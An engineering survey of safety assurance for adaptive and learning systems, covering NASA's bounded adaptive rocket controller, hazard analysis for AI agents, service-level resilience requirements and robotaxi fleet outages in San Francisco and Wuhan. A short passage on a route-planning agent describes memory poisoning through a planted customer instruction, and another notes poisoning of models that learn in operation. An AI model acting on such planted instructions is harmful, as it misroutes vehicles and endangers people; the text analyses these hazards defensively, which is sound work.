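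According to Jacklin, engineers who cannot show that an adaptive controller is reliable in all conditions can either give it a narrower task or monitor it in flight. He mentions a commercial autopilot with a button that levels the wings from as much as 75 degrees of roll. Its manufacturer certified it as a tool for the pilot rather than as an automatic adaptive controller. This lowered the burden of proof, but only because a pilot decides when to press the button.

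### A rocket with bounded adaptation

NASA's Space Launch System takes the narrower route. Its main controller uses scheduled gains, and an adaptive part multiplies the controller's commands by a single number *k*. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a design whose behaviour, without its limits and with a simplified filter, follows the equation

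(1/*c*) d*k*/d*t* = *K*ₑ*y*ₑ − *K*ₛ*y*ₛ − (*k* − 1)

The signal *y*ₑ, which grows when the rocket responds differently from a reference model, raises *k*. The signal *y*ₛ, which grows when the commands contain rapid oscillation, lowers *k*. This oscillation may come from the rocket bending or fuel sloshing. The adaptive controllers of the X-15 era inspired this damping part. The last term pulls *k* back towards 1, where the adaptive part has no effect. If both signals fall to zero, the difference between *k* and 1 shrinks in proportion to e^(−*ct*), where the constant *c* sets the speed.

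Early designs limited *k* to between 0.5 and 2. Those limits correspond to a common guideline for gain margins, so engineers could relate them to the conventional analysis. The team followed a "do no harm" principle, under which the adaptive part should do almost nothing while the rocket behaves as expected, and engineers must be able to switch it off. These choices address much of what went wrong with the MH-96, which was designed to run at the highest gain it could sustain.

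Limits on *k* did not guarantee stability, because a system that is stable at every fixed gain can still become unstable when the gain keeps changing. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the standard analyses for launch vehicles were not sufficient for the adaptive part, so NASA added a separate assessment of that part's stability. NASA also installed the software on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow responses, and flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

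The adaptive controller first flew on the rocket itself during the uncrewed Artemis I mission on 16 November 2022 and worked as intended. The rocket stayed within the expected range, so the flight was good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm. The evidence that it can save a rocket that leaves that range still comes from simulation and the F/A-18.

### Leaving learning out

Aviation rules leave little room for systems whose adaptation is not tightly bounded. Rockwell Collins and SIFT, in a study of adaptive and intelligent software, attributed this to the principle behind civil certification that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* explains that code must implement exactly what its specification contains, behave deterministically and be traceable to requirements. A learning algorithm's code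 can meet these conditions, but no requirement contains the values it will learn.

The FAA published a two-phase study by NASA and Honeywell of what software assurance would require for adaptive systems. For machine learning, however, regulators have mostly started with models that stay fixed in service. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA separates *learned* AI, whose training ends before use, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes a similar distinction in its guidance of the same year, which covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval.

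Under the car standards ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, developers also argue that the remaining risk of a known function is acceptable. A car that retrained itself on the road would be using data that nobody had specified or verified, and the argument for its release would cover only the car as it was before retraining.

Excluding learning in operation ties every test result to a known version and lets a thousand vans with the same software produce evidence about one another. After a crash, investigators can load the version that was running and repeat the event. If each van learned on its own streets, there would be a thousand different versions, each with a thousandth of the experience. An attacker would also have to get past the developer's checks to poison a frozen model, whereas they could poison one that learns in operation by staging misleading behaviour in front of it, such as waving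 at a crossing.

The disadvantage of restricting adaptation is harder to see, because it consists of accidents that adaptation might have prevented. VanZwieten and colleagues think an adaptive component like theirs might have saved three rockets lost in the 1990s, a Pegasus XL, a Conestoga and a Delta III, whose controllers relied on wrong models of the vehicle. They also cite a review of reusable launch vehicle data from 1990 to 2002, which found that better guidance and control might have mitigated 41 per cent of the failures that began in other subsystems. Both estimates were made in hindsight by people with an interest in the technology, and neither counts the working rockets that a faulty adaptive controller might have destroyed. Jacklin makes the same point about aircraft, warning that software able to compensate for damage can also make an undamaged aircraft unflyable.

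For most vehicles the choice is less stark. The vans can collect data while their developer trains a new model, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet. This keeps most of the benefit of learning if conditions change over months, but it is too slow for a load that shifts or a wing that breaks. The Space Launch System is a better precedent for those cases, because its conventional controller works on its own and its adaptive part has limited influence.

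Burton and McDermid would instead keep systems that adapt their own goals away from safety-related tasks in open surroundings, because nobody could assure that the new goals are appropriate. They do include learning after deployment in their definition of the systems they want to assure. By that standard, a van could revise its estimate of how likely people are to step out, but not how much risk to them is acceptable. This seems a sounder principle than banning all learning, although it offers no method for checking the revised estimate. Until there is one, excluding learning in operation is the safer default wherever a wrong estimate could injure someone before anybody notices it.

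### Software agents that change with fixed weights

A rule against models that learn would still allow many systems that change in use. A *software agent* built on a language model is a program in which the model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, its instructions, its stored memory and the outputs of its tools. The weights may stay fixed for months while the instructions, memory and tool outputs change.

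Suppose the delivery company uses such an agent to plan its vans' routes. The agent saves a note that a loading bay is free before nine, and still relies on it after the council turns the bay into a cycle lane. A customer writes in a delivery instruction that vans may always use the school's back gate, and the agent saves that too. The first case is drift and the second is poisoning, and both happen without retraining. People can at least read and delete the notes, because they are plain text, but they can't do this with a changed weight.

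New tools also change the agent. If the company connects it to the system that sends commands to the vans, the agent can impose a route instead of only suggesting one. Its model and memory stay the same, but an STPA diagram would need a new control action, which could be unsafe in four ways.

The model itself may change when its supplier replaces it. This is a developer's update, but another company makes it, and the delivery firm may learn of the change only when its old instructions produce different routes. The agent's earlier test results then apply to a model it no longer uses.

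Diemert and Weber's types still help to classify these changes. A new note that can affect a van's route is Type III, because nobody could list the possible notes in advance. Their reference diagram fits less well because the same model may detect a problem, select what to store and act on it, so there is no separate managing system for the analyst to examine.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt STPA to AI more broadly. They analysed three real systems: a linear model in the Netherlands that warns of blood infection in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system in Canada that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew on this work to write a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

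PHASE keeps the steps of STPA but changes what analysts look for. Losses include harms such as lost privacy or creativity as well as injuries. Analysts draw the boundaries around whole processes, such as collecting data or using the output, because developers control those better than they control what a model learns. A component's role may also change. The infection alarm is advice if a doctor can ignore it, but it in effect controls the doctor if the hospital requires doctors to follow it. An accuracy test of the model would not reveal this difference, because the software is the same in both cases.

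The part of PHASE most relevant to change is a class of loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities outgrow its safeguards through retraining, updates or wider use. The route-planning agent with its new connection to the vans would belong here. The same problem occurs without AI, for example when a factory speeds up a conveyor belt without moving the guard rail, and Diemert and Weber count changes in a component or its surroundings among the causes that STPA was meant to cover. Rismani and colleagues therefore go too far in calling this class unique to AI and in thinking that traditional STPA does not typically consider it. But a prompt to look for such changes is useful, since AI developers make them so often.

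The evidence for PHASE is similar to that for Diemert and Weber's method. The lead author carried out all three analyses, checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and refined the guideline after a pilot with graduate students. The study shows that the steps can be applied to quite different kinds of AI, but it did not measure how many hazards PHASE finds that other methods miss. Rismani and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the analysts' values and what they choose to include.

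None of the three systems was a software agent, but Rismani and colleagues expect that mapping who controls what would help with agents too. They acknowledge that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. For example, if the route-planning agent and a human dispatcher work out a plan together over twenty messages, an analyst would have to decide which of them gave the command.

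## Deriving resilience requirements for a whole service

A van that detects a serious fault, slows down and stops at the side of the road has met its own safety requirements. But the parcel is still on board, the customer does not know where it is, and the van may be standing beside fast traffic after dark, where another driver could hit it. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the service still has to arrange other transport, recover the van quickly to shorten the time at risk, and tell users, managers and maintenance staff what has happened so that they can make decisions and avoid a second accident. An engineer who writes requirements only for the van will leave these tasks out, because the van cannot do any of them alone.

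The number of vans that stop at once also matters. Suppose the delivery company has two recovery crews, and each takes half an hour to clear a van. If a network fault stops 40 vans at once, the crews need ten hours to clear them all. Each van behaves the same way as it would if it had stopped alone, so nobody could find this problem by examining one van.

The *service level* is the view of the whole service, with its vehicles, operators, networks and users. In 2020 Bloomfield and colleagues found no automotive standard that focused on safety or dependability at this level. Under their service-first approach, engineers assign requirements to roadside sensors and cloud systems as well as to vehicles.

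For example, the company might decide that no stopped van may block a lane for more than half an hour. Each van must then report its position, the control room must have crews on duty, and a single fault must not stop more vans than the crews can clear in that time, which is two vans if there are two crews. An engineer who started from the van might have thought of the position report, but would have had no reason to limit how many vans depend on one network.

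Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learned components, whose performance may change with the surroundings. If the van's camera software does worse in winter, the company could retrain it, check its output against another sensor, or keep the vans off the road after dusk. The company needs to consider the whole service to choose between these options.

### IEC 62853 and its four process views

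To derive the requirements systematically, Bloomfield and colleagues used IEC 62853, an international standard on the dependability of *open systems*. These are systems whose structure and boundaries keep changing, so that no single party understands the whole. The standard looks at a system's life cycle from four perspectives, which it calls process views:

- Consensus building: the parties agree on what the system is for and what they expect of it.
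- Accountability achievement: somebody answers for failures and explains them to the people affected.
- Failure response: the parties prepare for failures, keep the service going and limit the harm.
- Change accommodation: the parties adapt the system when its purpose or surroundings change.

Each view has a list of outcomes. The activities for achieving them come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a general standard on system life cycles, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe the number of activities as enormous. They thought IEC 62853 would be relatively easy to apply to a system already developed under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, but not in the car industry at the time. They limited their own work to failure response, the view closest to resilience.

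### Modelling the service with FRAM

They also needed a picture of the service that all the parties could understand, so they used a form of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed. In FRAM, analysts describe a system as a set of functions (things that people or machines do) and give each function up to six aspects. The function in the example below is restarting a van that has stopped on its route.

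| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The van's report that it has stopped |
| Output | The result | A van that drives on, or a request for another van |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | Nobody is standing close to the van |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | An operator and a network connection |
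| Control | What guides or limits the function | The restart procedure |
| Time | When the function must start or finish | Within two minutes of the stop |

The analysts connect the output of each function to the functions that depend on it, and ask how each function varies on an ordinary day. On a wet evening, more vans may stop than usual, so the operators take longer to reach each van. The waiting vans hold up traffic, which makes more vans stop. No part has failed, but small variations have reinforced each other until the service barely moves. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance.

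In Bloomfield and colleagues' diagram, the colour of a function shows who is responsible for it. Four yellow functions, for instance, belong to the car manufacturer. Their description of the notation covers only five aspects and omits time, which is unfortunate because the service can fail simply by being slow.

### The delivery service case

The team analysed a fictional delivery service. A sender loads a package into a driverless vehicle and requests the delivery by smartphone, and the recipient takes the package out at the destination. If the vehicle stops on the way, an operator tries to restart it and sends another vehicle if that fails. The team began with eight specifications.

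| Specification | Content |
|---|---|
| SS-001 | The sender loads the package and the receiver unloads it, both by hand |
| SS-002 | The sender requests delivery by smartphone after loading |
| SS-003 | The transport system orders the vehicle to start |
| SS-004 | The vehicle takes the package to its destination |
| SS-005 | The vehicle reports success to the receiver, or a serious failure to the receiver and the operations department |
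| SS-006 | The operations department deals with trouble on the way, for example by rebooting the vehicle's control system or arranging another vehicle |
| SS-007 | The operations department asks the development department for corrections if the cause is serious |
| SS-008 | The development department fixes the problem and changes the specifications if necessary |

This is a plausible first draft from people thinking about what they want to sell. It covers a single vehicle in trouble but not several at once, sets no time limit for any response, and does not provide for telling the sender that the delivery has failed.

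The procedure for improving the draft has seven steps:

1. Understand the outcomes in IEC 62853.
2. Turn them into resilience requirements for this service, such as permitted downtime and damage to avoid.
3. Check whether the specifications meet each requirement.
4. Evaluate whether the service achieves each outcome, or has a good reason for not achieving it yet.
5. If so, go on to development and operation, and keep monitoring the requirements there.
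6. If not, revise any requirements that are incomplete or inappropriate.
7. Revise or add specifications, and return to step 3.

The team recorded the results in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing an assurance case as a tree. Outcomes and requirements appear as goals, and the documents that show whether the service meets them appear as evidence. An engineer can therefore see which goals lack support while the service is still being designed and is easy to change.

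The second step matters most because it makes the standard's general wording specific to this service. Six of the ten published pairs show how the team did this.

| Outcome in IEC 62853 | Requirement for the delivery service |
|---|---|
| G1: Continue the service as far as possible, with the least disruption and damage | The same, for the autonomous delivery service |
| G2: Mitigate the immediate harm of failures | When the service stops, carry out recovery procedures for users, such as resuming the delivery and compensation |
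| G3: Mitigate longer-term harm, and sustain public confidence and improvement | Reduce long-term loss of service, and sustain trust and improvement |
| a1: Identify the key functions to protect | The same, for the autonomous delivery service |
| a7: Develop specific responses to some classes of fault and default responses to the others | Respond to expected faults with a specific process and to unexpected ones with a default process |
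| c3: Inform stakeholders and society in general about the response to a failure | Inform users, developers and maintainers |

Requirement a7 is valuable because it requires a response even to unexpected faults. But several of the others mostly repeat the standard with the service's name inserted, and none of the ten contains a figure, although the second step calls for limits on downtime and damage. An assessor could not test these requirements as written.

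Two of the team's requirements are also narrower than the outcomes they were derived from. The standard's G2 covers harm to anybody, whereas the team's version covers recovery for users. The standard's c3 includes society in general, but the team reduced this to users, developers and maintainers, which excludes, for example, a paramedic behind a stopped vehicle.

Repeating the loop added more than 20 specifications to the original eight. The team then coloured each goal by how well the improved specifications met it. Green goals were completely met and orange goals were partly met. The service could not meet yellow goals alone, but might if the developers also followed vehicle standards such as ISO 26262. Red goals remained unmet and needed further development or a check during operation. White and purple only organised the diagram.

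Some important goals did not reach green. The team could not fully identify the key functions to protect (a1), because that required a more detailed hazard analysis of the service than their brainstorming provided. The other responses depend on knowing these functions. They judged that flexible failure response and lasting trust need to be evaluated in operation, and that informing stakeholders also depends on the accountability and change views, which they had not considered in depth.

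Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the service was fictitious, that the hazard analysis was preliminary, and that they covered only one of the four process views. They leave applying the method to real systems for future work, but they consider it effective because it improved the specifications. The additions show that the first draft had gaps, but an experienced reviewer with a different checklist might have found the same ones. The team did not compare their method with another, and they do not list such a comparison among the open issues.

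### The San Francisco power cut

A real service, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, faced a similar test on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. If a car cannot determine whether to proceed, it requests confirmation from a remote operator and waits for the answer.

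Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The company detected the first dark signals at noon, and for some hours its cars crossed them without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. it began to recall cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

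Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. The figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and the broadcaster KQED both wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

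Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This is decent evidence about the individual car but little evidence about the service, because waiting cars could block everybody else.

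According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a San Francisco emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that dispatchers called it 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a regulatory conference in January, a Waymo representative had spoken of a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A few such obstructions are a small share of 1,593 stops, but they are still a serious failure of the service.

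### The requirement that was missing

The backlog shows how a rule that is safe for one car can stop a fleet. Waymo's accounts do not give the rate of requests or the time needed to answer one, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 500 vans each meet a dark signal every three minutes while moving, and ask for confirmation at a share *f* of these signals. Ten operators need half a minute per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If *m* vans are moving, they send *fm*/3 requests a minute, and the queue stops growing when

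*fm*/3 = 20, or *m* = 60/*f*

| Share of dark signals at which a van asks | Vans moving | Vans waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly all | A few | Under a minute or so |
| 15% | 400 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30% | 200 | 300 | 15 minutes |

The operators keep up at 10 per cent, but a modest increase in caution leaves a fifth of the fleet stopped in the road. The limit is 12 per cent, because 500 vans then send exactly 20 requests a minute. Testing one van would not reveal this, because a single van would always get a prompt answer.

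The missing requirement could have read: "When requests for remote help exceed what the operators can answer promptly, the service must reduce the requests or withdraw vehicles before they block traffic." The company could then assign this requirement to different parts of the service. If the vans request help at 30 per cent of dark signals, the company must have 25 operators instead of ten, withdraw 300 vans, or give the vans enough information to request help less often.

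This requirement follows from outcomes a1 and a7 in IEC 62853, provided that engineers recognise remote confirmation as a key function and treat a surge in demand as a fault. The method would not have guaranteed that they did. In the delivery case, a1 was one of the goals that brainstorming could not fully meet. A FRAM model would have been a useful prompt, because it would show that every car relies on the same operators, and an analyst who filled in the time aspect would have to state how long a car may wait.

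Such a requirement is easy to write after the event, but people had warned of the problem beforehand. The law scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and cars obstructing the road. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently.

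Waymo's changes closely match the missing requirement. The company told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and that staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. According to SFCTA, it also told the city that it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems. Adding operators alone would have been a weaker remedy, because an operator cannot help a car that is out of contact, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks.

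The hotline needed its own requirement, and a 2024 California law already contained one. KQED reports that the law requires operators, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. The delivery team's version of c3 would not have produced this rule, because it included only users, developers and maintainers.

The task of removing stalled cars also had no owner. City officials told the hearing in March 2026 that it was not their responsibility, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this, yet first responders had moved at least two of the cars. The consensus building view of IEC 62853 is meant to settle such questions beforehand. At the hearing, the emergency and fire departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative could not commit to it.

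### Fleet stoppages in 2026

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping across Wuhan, China, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, when a suspected system failure triggered safety stops (Caixin Global, 2026). A police officer quoted by GDN Online said that at least 100 cars were affected. According to *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026), the cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos in which other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind.

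Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step into heavy traffic. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man who spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while his emergency calls from the rear-seat screen failed. China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

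Police were still investigating the cause on 1 April. If one fault did stop all the cars, the company would have needed a limit on how many cars a single fault can stop, and a limit on remote-assistance requests would not have helped. In both cities, though, the support line failed when many people needed it at once. A company that sizes its support for scattered breakdowns will have this problem whatever causes a fleet-wide stoppage.

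Dozens of Waymo cars also got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and tow trucks had to remove some that had lost power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In FRAM terms, the cars that lost power had used up a resource, battery charge, while waiting for a road to clear.

On 18 November heavy rain flooded several streets. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that a car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. Pulling over at a flooded street is sensible for a car, but doing it so often on one trip suggests that the service should not have sent the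 car out, or should have ended the trip earlier.

Waymo responded faster in November 2026 than it had in December 2025, when it suspended service nearly six hours after the first lights went dark. In November it tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance, and paused service at about 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the blockage on Oak Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It agreed to pause service before the next storm, five days later (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

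An early pause keeps the streets clear, but it conflicts with the outcome of continuing the service as far as possible. The conflict matters little while passengers can easily take another taxi. It would matter more in a city where many people depended on robotaxis, or for a service that delivers medicines. Engineers can settle it only by deciding which trips the service must protect, which is again the unfinished goal a1.

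Regulators have begun to set service-level requirements themselves. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the state's 2026 rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials send electronic orders to clear an area. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the cars must leave within two minutes of an order. An assessor can test these requirements with a telephone and a stopwatch, unlike those in the delivery case. A useful test would run while hundreds of cars are also sending requests for help. CPUC (2026) records that its staff also asked Waymo for more information, and that in May the company supplied procedures for rider safety during operational disruptions.

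### Resilience by design

Research since TIGARS has tried to make resilience a regular part of vehicle development. Bloomfield and colleagues had found no standard for resilience at service level, and five years later Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu (2025), in *Resilience-By-Design*, found that the car industry still had none. They searched ISO's terminology database, found 70 entries for "resilience", and built a definition for vehicles from nine of them.

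Their proposal builds on existing safety and security work. Engineers first carry out the usual hazard analysis and its security counterpart, a threat analysis, on the vehicle's architecture. They then extend the results to other disruptions, such as lost communications and wrong data, and decide how the system should detect each one, limit the loss of function, contain the damage and recover. For example, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a car's steering and brakes through its entertainment system. A resilient car would have detected the intrusion, isolated the entertainment system, and reconnected it after a repair.

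The framework gives car makers a convenient place to add resilience, since they already do both analyses. But it is conceptual, and its examples concern disruptions within a single vehicle. Mpidi Bita and colleagues describe mobility as a system of many connected systems, yet their list of disruptive events does not include a shortage of people to answer requests. An engineer who followed the list might design each car to handle a traffic light that is out, but still overlook the queue of requests waiting for a person.

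Neither they nor Bloomfield and colleagues report using their method on a service that carries real passengers or parcels. Operators of such services have practical experience but publish little of the reasoning behind their changes. Waymo's filing describes the new alerts, the blackout marking and a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, but gives no analysis that would let an assessor trace these measures to requirements.

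## Making resilience requirements measurable

The delivery team's main goal was to continue the service as far as possible, with the least disruption and damage. No test could show that a service had missed this goal, because a service that takes six hours to recover may have recovered as fast as it could. "The service shall recover quickly" cannot be tested either. Before an assessor can test it, someone has to decide what to measure, how far that measure may fall, how soon it must recover, and how long the recovery must last.

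### The performance curve

The usual starting point is a curve, Q(t), which gives the share of normal performance that a system delivers at time *t*. Q is at 100 per cent before a disruption, drops when the disruption hits, and climbs back as the service recovers. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues, who were studying how communities withstand earthquakes, measured the loss as the area between full performance and this curve:

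Loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) d*t*

The integral runs from the start of the disruption to full recovery. If time is measured in minutes, the loss is in full-service minutes, so a fleet that runs at half strength for 20 minutes loses 10 full-service minutes.

Suppose a network fault hits two fleets of delivery vans at minute 0, and the company has set two requirements.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
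| Performance | Drops to 40%, stays there for 30 minutes, then recovers linearly to 100% at minute 90 | Drops to 10%, then recovers linearly to 100% at minute 40 |
| Loss | 0.6 × 30 + ½ × 0.6 × 60 = 36 minutes | ½ × 0.9 × 40 = 18 minutes |
| "Back to 80% within 60 minutes" | Fails, after 70 minutes | Passes, after about 31 minutes |
| "Never below 30%" | Passes, with a minimum of 40% | Fails, with a minimum of 10% |

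Fleet B loses half as much as fleet A, so a company that looked only at the loss would prefer it. That may be right for ordinary parcels. If some of the vans carry urgent medicines, fleet A may be better, because four in ten of its vans keep running throughout and the dispatcher can give them the urgent trips. Fleet B has fewer than three in ten running for the first nine minutes.

Two fleets can also lose the same amount of service in different ways. A fleet that runs at 90 per cent for three hours loses 18 full-service minutes, the same as fleet B, but it passes both requirements and few customers would notice. The loss, the recovery time and the minimum service level therefore need separate limits.

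The result also depends on what Q measures. If Q is the share of vans in service, a van parked in a depot counts the same as one blocking a junction. When Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the power cut, Q measured this way fell towards zero, although an earlier suspension would have kept more cars out of the junctions. A required minimum of 30 per cent for Q would have discouraged the company from suspending at all. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate limit on harm, such as the number of vans blocking a lane, and giving it priority over the limits on service.

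### Recoverability and durability

A fleet could return to 80 per cent at minute 59, collapse again at minute 61, and still meet the requirement to recover within 60 minutes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, close this loophole with two conditions: *recoverability*, which requires the system to return to compliance within time α of a violation, and *durability*, which requires it to then stay compliant for at least time β.

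They write both in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for precise statements about how measured quantities change over time. If φ stands for "Q is at least 80 per cent", the requirement is

¬φ U≤α (G<β φ)

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". In words, φ stays false until some moment no later than α, and from that moment it stays true for a period β.

Software can check a recording against this formula and calculate two margins. The first is α minus the recovery time, and the second is the time the system stayed compliant minus β. A negative margin means the system missed that bound. If α is 60 minutes, β is 120 minutes and neither fleet relapses in the six hours after the fault, fleet A's margins are (−10, 170) and fleet B's are (29, 209). The margins don't reflect fleet B's drop to 10 per cent, so the company still needs its separate minimum.

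Chen and colleagues keep the margins separate because adding them would let a long stable period make up for a late recovery. They treat (2, 5) and (3, 3) as incomparable, since the first system is more durable and the second recovers sooner. But they rank (1, 1) above (−2, 3), because only (1, 1) meets both bounds. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses the same ranking to choose between control strategies.

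A vehicle simulation in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) shows why durability matters. The experimenters simultaneously delayed the engine-speed readings and froze the accelerator-pedal sensor. The vehicle misbehaved from second 170 to second 300, except for a recovery between seconds 190 and 230. With α at 30 seconds and β at 60, its margins would be (10, −20), because it recovered within 20 seconds but the recovery lasted only 40. A tester who stopped recording at second 230 would have reported a successful recovery.

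Small differences in wording can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues simulated a drone that delivers packages to two rooftops, with α and β both set to 4 seconds. The load made the drone spiral, and it repeatedly came within 1.5 metres of a building. They tried two versions of the requirement to keep clear:

- Each time the drone comes too close, it must recover within 4 seconds. It missed this by a quarter of a second in the worst episode.
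- Within 4 seconds, the drone must reach a state from which it never comes too close again. It missed this by 73 seconds.

The length of the recording also affects the result. The drone never broke its height limit of 120 metres, yet when Chen and colleagues applied the requirement to every moment of the flight, its worst durability margin was −4 seconds. This was the margin at the last moment of the flight, when no recording remained to show the drone staying compliant. Testers should therefore keep recording for at least β after the last moment they want to judge.

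Chen and colleagues describe the drone's misses as relatively small and the mission as resilient overall. They reach a similar verdict on a simulated flock of 30 agents that missed its 30-second recovery bound, α, by 42.7 seconds in the worst case. Accepting misses after the test is harmless in a demonstration of a new logic, where the drone's bounds were chosen for illustration, but it would make the bounds in an assurance case pointless. If a miss of 42.7 seconds is tolerable, the engineers should have set α higher before the test.

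The bounds have to come from what people need the service for. *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a family that buys a self-driving car to take the children to school. The car must arrive on time each morning, and the arrangement must work for the whole school year. The first need might allow a delay of ten minutes, which engineers can test. They cannot test a β of one year before the car goes on sale, so evidence for it has to come partly from operation.

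### Requirements that may bend

Some requirements cannot hold in every condition, and a system under stress may have to give up one to keep another. *RELAX* (2010), by Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, introduced a language of the same name for specifying which requirements a system may relax. Engineers first separate these from the *invariants*, which must always hold. They then rewrite the relaxable requirements with phrases such as "as early as possible", "as many as possible" or "as close as possible to". They also record the environmental conditions that make each relaxation necessary and how the system can detect them.

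For the delivery service, an entry could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Invariant | No stopped van SHALL block a lane for more than 30 minutes |
| Relaxed requirement | AS MANY vans AS POSSIBLE SHALL continue their deliveries |
| ENV: the relevant facts about the surroundings | The number of vans blocking a lane |
| MON: what the system can observe | The vans' position reports |
| REL: how the observations reveal the facts | A van that reports the same position in a lane for two minutes is blocking it |
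| DEP: the effect on other requirements | More vans on the road send more requests to the operators, which could delay clearing a lane |

Filling in the entry can expose a problem. A van that has lost its connection reports no position, so a network fault would hide the vans it had stopped. The company would have to treat a missing report as a possible blockage. Whittle and colleagues found a similar problem with a smart fridge meant to track its contents. Radio tags would miss untagged and half-eaten food, so the team added cameras and weight sensors.

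RELAX gets its precise meaning from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. For example, "roughly two" could be fully true of 2, half true of 2.25, and false of anything below 1.5 or above 2.5. If the fridge detects eight of ten packages, it satisfies "as many packages as possible" to a degree slightly below 1.

A requirement that an event happen "as early as possible" is hard to test, because the degree to which it is satisfied falls as time passes but never reaches zero. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase technically allows the event at any later time, so a requirement that relies on it alone cannot fail. Adding a fixed limit solves this problem. In another of their examples, a smart home must keep an elderly resident's liquid intake as close as possible to the ideal during the day and ensure a minimum before bedtime. Similarly, the delivery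 service could be required to return to 80 per cent as early as possible and in any case within 60 minutes.

In 2010 no industrial partner had yet applied RELAX independently, and Whittle and colleagues had not built tools to analyse its requirements. Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, take the idea further by giving each requirement an ideal version and a minimum version in STL. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. If the vehicle loses sight of the pipe, it should find the pipe again within 5 seconds, but in murky water it may take up to 15. Software on the vehicle calculates the least it must weaken the requirement for the vehicle to meet it, and tightens the requirement again when the water clears.

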